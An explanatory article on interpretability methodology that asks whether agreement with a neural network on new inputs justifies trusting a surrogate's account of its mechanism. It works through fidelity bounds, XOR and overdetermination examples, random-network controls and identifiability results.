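# Is accurate prediction on new data enough to trust an extracted model of an AI?

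## What an extracted model is and how it is tested

A training procedure produces a neural network by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the steps that lead from input to answer; the weights determine them. A doctor could print out every weight of a network that predicts which stroke patients will die and still not know why it puts one patient at high risk. Researchers often build a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, that behaves like the network they want to explain, called the *target network*, and study the surrogate instead. The target network's *mechanism* is the set of intermediate steps by which it turns an input into an output, together with the way those steps depend on each other.

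The usual way to test an extracted model is to run it and the target network on inputs that weren't used to build the model, and measure how often their outputs agree. Many extracted models pass this test easily, but the question is what passing shows about the target network's mechanism.

### The main kinds of surrogate

The simplest approach ignores the inside of the target network. A researcher feeds the network inputs, records its outputs, and fits a transparent model, called a surrogate, to those records. The surrogate can be a linear formula, a decision tree, or a list of if-then rules. Because it is fitted to the network's outputs rather than the true answers, it learns to reproduce the network's mistakes too. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), most methods for extracting rules from feedforward networks (those in which information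 runs one way, from input to output) rely on a surrogate, though some also fit it to the network's hidden units.

Rules can also be extracted directly from a network's weights. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives the example of a toy network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from their colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The network computes two weighted sums, sets each to zero if it is negative, adds them, and outputs "ripe" if the total is large enough. The extracted rules are much easier to read. They classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big. The rules and the network agree on all six combinations of colour and size.

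A *circuit* is a surrogate made from the target network's own parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a subset of the neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. The paper tests a circuit by deleting everything else and running what remains as if it were a complete network. Someone then has to work out what each remaining neuron computes.

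That last step is hard in a language model, because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced part of the network with something easier to interpret. Each layer of a language model normally has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, which processes it at each position. The researchers trained a *transcoder*, a second network that takes a layer's input and predicts what the perceptron blocks will output. A penalty during training keeps all but a few of its units inactive at any moment, which is meant to make each unit represent one recognisable thing. Replacing the real blocks with the transcoder's predictions, while leaving attention alone, gives a complete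 *replacement model* that predicts the next word from a prompt.

A researcher can also start by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task, then search the target network for parts that might represent the algorithm's variables. The *alignment map* is the function that matches parts of the network's internal state to the variables they represent. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try, so in practice researchers test the few they think of.

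### Fidelity, and the inputs behind it

*Fidelity* is the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the target network's. For a target network f, a surrogate S and a set of n inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs x for which S(x) = f(x)) ÷ n

The "circuit error" that Méloux and colleagues use is one minus this share. When outputs are numbers on a continuous scale, exact matches are rare and closeness has to do instead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses

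R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − S(x))²) ÷ (variance of f(x))

which equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always guessing the network's average output. For language models, researchers usually count how often the two models rank the same next token (a word or piece of a word) first, or they compare the full probability distributions with a measure called KL divergence.

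These formulas don't include the true answer, so fidelity differs from accuracy. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs and got a fidelity of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the surrogate's R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs.

The score can also compare different outputs: a transcoder's output with the layer's, or the replacement model's final prediction with the original's. A method can do better on one comparison and worse on the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear correction. The result matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the layers' outputs considerably worse.

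A rule list with one rule for each input used to build it would score a perfect 1 on those inputs but give no predictions for any others. Testers therefore use a *fresh sample*, which is a set of new inputs from the same source. The *input distribution* describes which kinds of input come from that source and how often. A surrogate has *predictive stability* if its fidelity stays high on new inputs. A claim of predictive stability is incomplete unless it names the distribution, because average fidelity can be high even when fidelity is low on some kinds of input.

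Lal and Mithal trained a small network to judge whether cars are acceptable to buyers, then fitted a decision tree to its outputs. The tree matched the network on 95.1% of the test data, but on only 38.5% of the test cases that the network got wrong. The second figure is rough, because the scores are consistent with only 13 such cases, 5 of them matches. Since there were only two possible verdicts, the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a mistaken network. It therefore made the network look more accurate than it was on the cases that a person looking for faults would want to see.

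Eshbaugh found a similar drop with California house prices. A linear surrogate for a network trained on the middle 80% of areas by income had a fidelity of about 0.65 in those areas but 0.289 in the poorest tenth.

Fidelity scores from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The higher score is not clear evidence of progress, because the two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts. The 2025 test used varied text and left out every prompt on which the original was at least 80% confident, to avoid easy tokens. The 2026 test used a fixed set of prompts about memory in AI agents.

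### Four claims that often share one score

People who report a high fidelity may have any of these in mind:

1. The surrogate gives the target network's outputs on new inputs of the same kind.
2. It gives the target network's outputs on other kinds of input as well.
3. Its intermediate steps correspond to intermediate steps in the target network.
4. If someone forces an intermediate value to change in both, their outputs change in the same way.

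Predictive stability is direct evidence for only one item on the list, same-kind agreement. The car and housing results show how quickly agreement can fail on other inputs. The rule-extraction literature also separates matching predictions from matching steps. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which concerns predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns the process behind them, and warns that the first does not guarantee the second. In the tomato network, for example, the two hidden units take identical values on each of the six tomatoes, so the network does the same work twice. The rules are correct about every tomato but do not show this duplication.

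*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction between describing a system's observed behaviour, predicting it on new distributions, and controlling it through interventions. Each goal requires different tests of the surrogate, and good results on the tests for one goal are no evidence about the others unless a further argument connects them.

In published work, a shift from matching outputs to a conclusion about internal steps can be easy to miss. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports finding no circuits of a certain type in its smallest model, and takes the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. The agreement makes a gross failure of the transcoder unlikely, but it cannot show that the transcoder would have revealed such a circuit if the model had one.

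To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model, which freezes the original's attention patterns and adds a correction wherever the transcoder falls short. The two models' outputs must match exactly on that prompt, because the corrections supply whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Ameisen and colleagues state that this match "does not guarantee" that the two models use the same mechanisms, so they test this separately by disturbing both models and comparing the effects.

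### Two ways to compute XOR

The gap between matching outputs and matching steps needs neither noise nor unusual inputs. It exists in one of the smallest functions there is. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- either but not both: (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- one without the other: (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

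The either-but-not-both formula first works out x OR y and x AND y, then combines them:

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The one-without-the-other formula goes through different intermediate values:

| x | y | x AND NOT y | y AND NOT x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
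| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a target network computes XOR as "A without B, or B without A", and a researcher proposes "A or B, but not both" as a surrogate. Their outputs match on all four possible inputs, so fidelity is 1 on any sample, new or old, regardless of how often each input appears. Predictive stability is therefore perfect, but the surrogate is wrong about the steps the network uses. A larger test set would not reveal this error, and there are no other inputs to try.

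The tables show that the two formulas are different computations, not just one computation under different labels. The either-but-not-both formula produces the same pair of intermediate values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so that pair doesn't show which input was 1. The one-without-the-other formula produces different pairs for those inputs, but it produces the same pair for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the either-but-not-both formula distinguishes. Relabelling can't separate inputs that share a pair, so it can't turn one formula into the other.

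There are other candidates too. Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and negation within a depth of three. All of them give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a researcher cannot tell from input-output evidence which one a system uses. In statistical terms, the mechanism is unidentified. To tell the formulas apart, a researcher has to look at the intermediate values, or force one to change and watch the output.

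### Who needs to know

Someone who only wants XOR's answers can use either formula. The difference matters when someone uses the surrogate to judge or repair the system it models. An engineer who trusts the either-but-not-both formula might try to disable the part of the network that detects "both inputs are 1", but a network that computes XOR the other way has no such part.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, two of them neural networks, on records from a large stroke trial. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 using only their predictions. The surrogates it wrote had a mean R² of 0.976 on test patients, and it reported the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. These flaws were large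 faults in the models' outputs, so an accurate description of those outputs was the right tool for finding them. Even so, of the reported problems that a program could check, 15% were not found in the audited model.

The same study shows that a high score can hide a fault in the model. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a simpler surrogate with 42 terms, only two of which combined a pair of inputs. Eight of the 32 models underestimated the risk for patients who met two or three conditions at once, and a formula of this form cannot represent that fault exactly. The surrogate's R² still averaged 0.959 and never fell below 0.904 for any model. A hospital that examined this surrogate instead of the model would see a high R² but no term identifying the patients whose risk was underestimated.

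Regulators may be in an even weaker position, since many will read the explanation without running any test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss systems that translate a network's internal state into English. They fear that a regulator will treat such an explanation as a reliable account of what the network was doing, and the absence of one as clearing the network of wrongdoing. They see the same weakness in transcoders. If two mechanisms always give the same output in tests, a check on outputs rates them as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of the surrogate correspond to nothing in the original.

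## What agreement on fresh samples guarantees

The fresh-sample test is hard to improve on for finding out how often a surrogate will differ from its target network on new inputs of the same kind, even though the XOR example makes it look weak. Random sampling puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on that rate, and the researcher needs only the two models' outputs. The guarantee applies equally to a short rule list and to a replacement model built from transcoders.

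### The limit after a clean test

Let p be the true disagreement rate, meaning the probability that the surrogate and the target network give different outputs on an input drawn at random from the distribution. Nobody can measure p directly without running every possible input. Suppose that a researcher draws n inputs independently and finds no disagreements. Each input produces agreement with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n agreements in a row is

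(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). Now let δ be the risk of error that the researcher will accept. If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, the right-hand side is smaller than δ, so a surrogate that bad would pass the test with probability below δ. After a clean test the researcher can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) ÷ n

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves this for a classifier's errors. The result also holds for surrogates if the target network's output is treated as the right answer. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the same arithmetic to remind surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n operations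 could still have a true rate as high as 3/n.

The 95% describes how reliably a test of this size rejects inaccurate surrogates. A surrogate with a disagreement rate above 0.03% would pass less than 5% of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the target network, so a network with a billion weights needs no more test inputs than one with a hundred. The researcher only has to be able to sample from the input distribution, not know what it looks like.

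Most surrogates disagree with their target at least occasionally. If the researcher finds k disagreements among n inputs, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.012, so a surrogate that disagreed on 200 inputs, or 2%, has a true disagreement rate of at most 3.2%. The formula is simple, but its limit is needlessly loose when disagreements are rare. With k = 0 it gives 1.2%, forty times the limit above. Langford recommends computing the exact limit from the binomial distribution, which is about 2.25% for 200 disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality also works for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it can limit the average squared difference between two predicted probabilities.

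### Choosing the surrogate and the samples

The guarantee requires the researcher to settle on a surrogate before seeing the test inputs. Otherwise a surrogate could pass by memorising them.

A milder version of this problem is common. A researcher builds M candidate surrogates, runs them all on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagreed. Each bad candidate had its own chance of passing by luck, and those chances can add up. To keep the total risk below δ, the researcher has to allow each candidate a risk of only δ/M, which changes the limit to

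p ≤ ln(M/δ) ÷ n

The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates, M, because it depends on the logarithm of M. It goes from 0.03% with one candidate to 0.076% with 100 and 0.17% with a million. M has to include the candidates that the researcher discarded, which published papers don't always report. Testing the chosen candidate on a second fresh sample avoids the increase.

Langford also gives a more general form, the Occam's Razor bound, that covers a surrogate tested on the same inputs used to fit it. The researcher chooses a language for writing surrogates in advance, and the bound treats a surrogate that takes b bits to write as if it had been chosen from 2ᵇ candidates. A rule list of 1,000 bits that matched the network on all 10,000 of the inputs used to build it would have a disagreement rate of at most about 7%. For a transcoder with millions of weights, the same calculation gives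 an uninformative limit above 100%. Short surrogates therefore have a statistical advantage as well as being easier to read, but large ones need to be tested on fresh inputs.

Independence is harder to ensure. Langford calls it the "only unverifiable assumption" in his results, and gives weather forecasting as an example where it holds only roughly, since one day's weather resembles the next. Text has the same problem, so ten thousand tokens from a few long documents may carry much less information than ten thousand from separate documents. A hand-picked set of prompts, like the one behind the 98.7% agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, isn't a random sample from a larger set, so the formulas don't extend its score to other prompts.

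### Rare inputs and changed conditions

A disagreement rate of 0.03% can still mean many disagreements. If people use a network a million times a day, a surrogate with that rate would be wrong about it 300 times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. A test can therefore miss rare failures even when its queries come from the right distribution. A tester needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that happens once in a million inputs.

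The disagreements may also all fall on one kind of input. Suppose a type of patient makes up 0.1% of the cases in a hospital's records. Even if the surrogate matches the network on all 10,000 randomly drawn test cases, it could still disagree with the network on 30% of patients of that type. If the type makes up 0.03% or less of the cases, it could disagree on every one. Testing agreement on a small group therefore requires a separate sample from that group, and the n in the formula is then that sample's size.

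Jones and colleagues partly overcame the problem of scale. They measured the probability that each query would lead to a bad output, not just whether it did, and extrapolated from the ten highest-scoring queries. With 900 queries they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. A researcher could try something similar with surrogates by recording how far apart the two models' probabilities are, not just whether their top answers differ. This would not help with disagreements caused by a rule in the network that no test input triggers, because the test results would show no trend to extrapolate.

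All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the inputs on which the two models disagree become 100 times as common, a true disagreement rate of 0.03% becomes 3%, or 30,000 disagreements in a million uses. More generally, if no input becomes more than B times as common as it was in the test, the new disagreement rate is at most B times the old one.

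An input's *density ratio* is how many times more common it becomes. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much work on this kind of shift assumes either that the ratio has a ceiling or that its exact value is known. A tester often has neither. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow, then used by a customer who drives in snow on almost every trip. If snow made up one in 10,000 test scenes, B would be close to 10,000, and the limit of 0.03% would become 300%.

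A researcher who knows how the inputs will change can correct for the change by giving more weight to test inputs that will become more common. This doesn't help if the test found no disagreements, because the estimated disagreement rate is zero under any weights, and inputs missing from the sample still don't affect it.

There is some evidence that surrogates get worse under such shifts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code. The researchers used standard tools to simplify the networks' internal states, then compared the simplified versions with the originals. The match was consistently closer on familiar kinds of input than on tests that required generalisation. Sometimes the original generalised and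 the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better, so simplification could make a network look either worse or better than it was.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks develop during training, recommends turning such shifts into a test. The researcher chooses new inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but the obvious shortcuts should fail, then checks whether the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour. Like a deliberate search for disagreements, this is a more demanding test than another sample from the old distribution. It can rule out explanations that depend on a shortcut, but it still compares outputs, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that also agree on the new inputs.

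### Fidelity near the input being explained

Many explanations concern a single prediction, such as why a model rejected one person's loan application. A popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the target model on them, and fits a simple surrogate to the results, giving the most weight to the closest copies. Researchers also measure the surrogate's fidelity on altered copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures fidelity with R² and takes a high value to mean that the explanation can be trusted to describe how the model behaves around that input.

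Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested whether a surrogate that scores well across a neighbourhood also matches the original model well near the centre. He trained a small neural network on 2,000 noisy examples to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, with a predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one, he scattered 3,000 random points to fit a surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. Each surrogate was a logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary.

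He measured the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities, and also a score called *Target-Model Skill*:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared disagreement) ÷ (reference's squared disagreement)

The reference is a simple predictor that the researcher names in advance. Burger used a constant, the network's average output on the fitting points, which makes the score very similar to R².

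| Distance from the input being explained | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall skill of 0.742 accurately summarises the points tested, but most of those points were far from the input being explained. Close to that input, the squared disagreement was twice as large as it was overall, and the surrogate did only modestly better than a constant prediction. At the explained inputs themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the model's by 0.19 on average. Drawing more samples from the same neighbourhood would only have given a more precise estimate of the overall skill.

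The experiment probably exaggerates how bad a careful local explanation would be. Burger chose locations on the network's decision boundary, which curves in ways a straight line can't follow. He also scattered the points over an area about as wide as the crescents, and fitted the surrogate without LIME's extra weight on nearby points. But in any test, the overall error is an average of the errors in each region, weighted by how many test points fall there, so a surrogate can be badly wrong in a small region without raising the overall error much.

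The altered copies used by local methods may also not resemble the inputs the model will receive. Burger generated copies of people in a US census dataset by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the copies were impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. Most people have zero for both, and random noise pushes each below zero half the time. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. With samples like these, a sampling guarantee would mainly cover people who can't exist. On a different set of features, LIME's own generator produced impossible values in only 0.2% of copies, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

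Checking local explanations from outside is harder still. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider auditors who see a provider's decisions and the explanation for each one, and look for inconsistencies between them. They prove that such auditors may need a very large number of queries, especially when inputs have many features, and that the number depends on the size of the area each explanation covers.

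### Equal fidelity with different explanations

For each test input, the derivation of the sampling limits uses only whether the two outputs matched, so it would also hold if the surrogate were a lookup table. The limits therefore apply widely, but they contain no information about intermediate steps. For example, p is exactly zero for the two XOR formulas, even though their intermediate steps differ.

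In a practical case from Burger's results, some explanations changed while the fidelity barely did. He used LIME's fitting procedure to explain 250 predictions of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) trained on the census data. He varied only how the nearby samples were constructed, for example by shuffling the values of some features among them. Across five such variations, the squared disagreement between the surrogate and the forest on real people held out from fitting stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. In 20% of cases, though, shuffling all the features changed which one the surrogate ranked as most important.

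Some of that is noise, since redrawing the samples without shuffling changed the top feature in 8% of cases. The rest is still a problem for anyone who wants to know the main reason for a decision, because the fidelity scores give almost no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Statisticians call the set of all models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*, and it can be large.

### What a close copy can leave out

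A surrogate can also score highly while missing the part of a network that made the network worth using. Eshbaugh studied this with the *linearity score*, λ(f), the R² between a network f and a linear surrogate fitted to its outputs. A score near 1 means a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network's outputs almost perfectly. The score describes the function the network learned, which may be more or less linear than the real relationship in the data.

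Across synthetic and real regression datasets, Eshbaugh found surrogates that had high linearity scores but had lost the network's advantage over simpler models. The surrogate for the insurance network is a clear example.

The loss is less surprising than it sounds, because the network's R² on real costs was only 0.09 higher than the ordinary linear model's (0.87 against 0.78). The surrogate's fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, and that 8% could contain most of the network's advantage. The surrogate scored 0.67 on real costs. Even if the network's only errors had been unpredictable noise, a surrogate with this fidelity would have scored about 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80, barely above the ordinary model.

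A linear surrogate was bound to lose the network's non-linear gains, because on the data used for fitting, no linear formula can have a smaller squared error than the linear model fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh adds that this loss can't be detected from the fidelity score. A score of 0.92 means that the surrogate captured most of the variation in the network's outputs, but a simpler model could have captured much of that variation too, so the score doesn't show that the surrogate captured most of what the network learned.

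Eshbaugh's full results for California house prices compare fidelity with accuracy in three groups of areas. The network was trained only on the middle group. Errors are root-mean-square, measured against real prices, so lower is better.

| Areas by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
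| Richest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle and richest groups, but the surrogate's error was 38% higher than the network's in the middle group and 9% lower in the richest. Someone who used the surrogate to judge how well the network predicts prices in rich areas would have overestimated the network's accuracy. The poorest areas had by far the lowest fidelity, yet the gap between the two models' errors was smaller there than in the middle group. R² divides by the spread of the network's outputs, so it can fall just because a group's predictions are all similar. None of these scores is high, so the housing results are weaker evidence about close copies than the insurance result. But they show that fidelity is a poor guide to which model is more accurate, and by how much.

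Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts accurately and still not give scientists insight into the phenomenon itself. For example, a linear surrogate of the insurance network might describe that network's outputs well, but it would be a mistake to read the surrogate's weights as the causes of medical costs.

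## Why many different models can pass the same test

As the XOR formulas showed, no test on new samples can distinguish between surrogates that always give the network's output. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence fits only one value of it, apart from differences they have agreed to ignore, such as the numbering of a network's neurons. Whether a mechanism is identifiable depends on the network, what a researcher can measure, and which explanations they consider.

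### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by treating every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about the network. The researcher has to choose:

- a distribution of queries, μ: which questions the surrogate should answer, and how much each one counts
- a class of admissible surrogates, such as all circuits, or all rule lists with at most ten rules
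- an error measure, D: how far the surrogate's answer is from the network's

Some queries concern ordinary behaviour, such as the network's output on a particular input. Others concern an *intervention*, in which someone forces an internal value to change and observes the effect. The *risk* of a surrogate e is its average error:

L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

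The task is identifiable if exactly one surrogate in the class has the lowest risk, up to the agreed symmetries.

In every query of a fresh-sample test, the researcher supplies an input and records the output. If D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the risk is the disagreement rate p. All 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues counted have a risk of zero, so the choice among them is not identifiable from such queries, however large the sample.

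Narrowing the test doesn't help either. Suppose at least one surrogate in the class answers every query correctly. Adding queries can rule out some of the error-free surrogates, but removing a query can't rule out any of them and may let others pass. For example, if a researcher leaves the input (1, 1) out of the XOR test, "x OR y" passes as well.

This argument only covers surrogates that match perfectly, and most real ones don't. If there are two equally common inputs and each of two surrogates is wrong about a different one, the surrogates tie. Dropping one input from the test gives exactly one surrogate a perfect score, but only because the test no longer includes the input it gets wrong.

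A researcher who wants a unique answer can instead add a new kind of query or allow fewer surrogates. Which is more likely to help depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

### One output, two pathways

*Underspecification* means that the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, even if the network works in only one way. The XOR formulas are an example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the class of surrogates in such cases, for instance by preferring simple ones. This singles out one explanation more often, but that explanation may be wrong. "Either but not both" takes four logical operations and "one without the other" takes five, so a researcher who preferred the shorter formula would choose the first even if the network used the second.

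*Overdetermination* means that the network itself contains several pathways, each enough to produce the output on its own. The paper illustrates this with a small system. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. The output always equals X, and it would still equal X if one of the nodes were missing.

The candidate explanations are the four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full system's. Three of the four pass. The empty circuit fails because it always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.

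Choosing the smallest circuit that passes still leaves two candidates, one with only A and one with only B. The two nodes play identical roles, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. Preferring small circuits also rules out the only candidate that includes both pathways.

Interventions distinguish between circuits that pass the same test. The table shows what happens when X is 0 and the researcher forces one node to 1. Changing a node has no effect on a circuit that leaves that node out.

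| | Output for normal inputs | X is 0, A forced to 1 | X is 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full system in every column. The researcher made the task identifiable by adding two kinds of query, without changing the system or the class of explanations.

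The example is easy because anyone can see which nodes to force. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. The paper cites experiments on language models in which researchers deleted a component that appeared important and the behaviour barely changed, because other parts compensated. This doesn't show that the component was idle before the deletion.

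### Comparing with a random network

The paper takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Methods for explaining neural networks can similarly return plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

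The proposed control is to give a copy of the target network random weights, run the same explanation method on it, and compare the scores. The researcher repeats this with B random networks and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper tries this on *probes*, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal state. One experiment used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative far better than guessing, but none beat the probes on random networks by a statistically significant margin. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

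A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. This time the researchers kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, and probes on the last random layer reached about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training those layers had helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

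Researchers can apply the same control to extracted models. If a method produces surrogates that fit random networks as well as trained ones, high fidelity to the trained network is poor evidence that the surrogate captured anything the network learned. The fit to a random network is not itself an error, because a random network also computes a function, which the surrogate may describe accurately.

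The random-network control protects against explanations that would have appeared anyway, but it can't solve identifiability, the separate problem of determining which explanation is right. Two XOR formulas with identical outputs would beat the random networks by exactly the same margin.

### What behaviour can and cannot settle

Mathematicians have proved both discouraging and encouraging results about how much a researcher could learn from inputs and outputs alone, given complete freedom to choose the inputs. The results depend on what the researcher is allowed to assume beforehand.

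In 1956, Edward Moore studied machines that have a finite number of internal states, read symbols one at a time, and follow a fixed rule for moving between states. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the rule that fits the observations could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Finite observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

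For example, a machine that reads 0s and 1s and reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s needs only two states. But someone who tests such a machine on sequences of up to 1,000 symbols can't rule out that it is a much larger one that also counts symbols and starts giving wrong answers at the 1,001st.

Moore's theorem doesn't conflict with the sampling limits in the previous section. Those limits accept a small risk of error and apply only to inputs from the tested distribution, while Moore was concerned with certainty about every possible input. His theorem also describes a different problem from XOR, because his rival machines differ on some input the tester hasn't tried yet, while the XOR formulas agree on every input.

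The theorem assumes no limit on the machine's size. If the researcher knows that the machine has at most n states and can restart it at will, a finite experiment is enough. Any two such machines that behave differently will do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 symbols, so trying every sequence of that length determines the machine's behaviour on every input. With two symbols, this takes 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) sequences for ten states, but 2⁹⁹ for 50 states, which is too many to run.

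Knowing a machine's complete behaviour is not enough to determine its internal states. A standard theorem of automata theory shows that exactly one machine with the fewest possible states produces a given behaviour, apart from the names of the states. One builds it by treating two input histories as the same state if no future input could make their outputs differ. But the real machine may have more states than necessary. For example, two states are enough to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, but a machine could instead use four, counting 1s in a cycle (0, 1, 2, 3, then 0 again) and reporting "odd" at 1 and 3. Its outputs would always match those of the two-state machine. The uniqueness of the smallest machine is therefore not evidence of how many states the real machine uses.

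Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved an encouraging result in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*: a researcher can often recover a neural network's layers and weights just by choosing inputs and observing outputs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This makes the network's output *piecewise linear*, meaning that a plot of it would show flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease lies where some neuron switches on or off.

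A network with one neuron shows how creases reveal weights:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6)

The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 6. Anyone can find both numbers by trying inputs. But 1 × max(0, 6x − 12) gives the same output for every x, so the outputs don't show how the 6 is divided between the incoming and outgoing weights. Rolnick and Körding therefore recover weights only up to this kind of *scaling*, and up to the order of the neurons within each layer. Neither ambiguity matters much to someone studying the mechanism.

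With more inputs and layers, the method works as follows:

1. Query points along long lines through the space of inputs, and narrow down the places where the slope changes.
2. Around each such place, query more points to work out the direction of the crease.
3. Check whether the crease continues straight far away. If it does, it belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its position gives that neuron's incoming weights.
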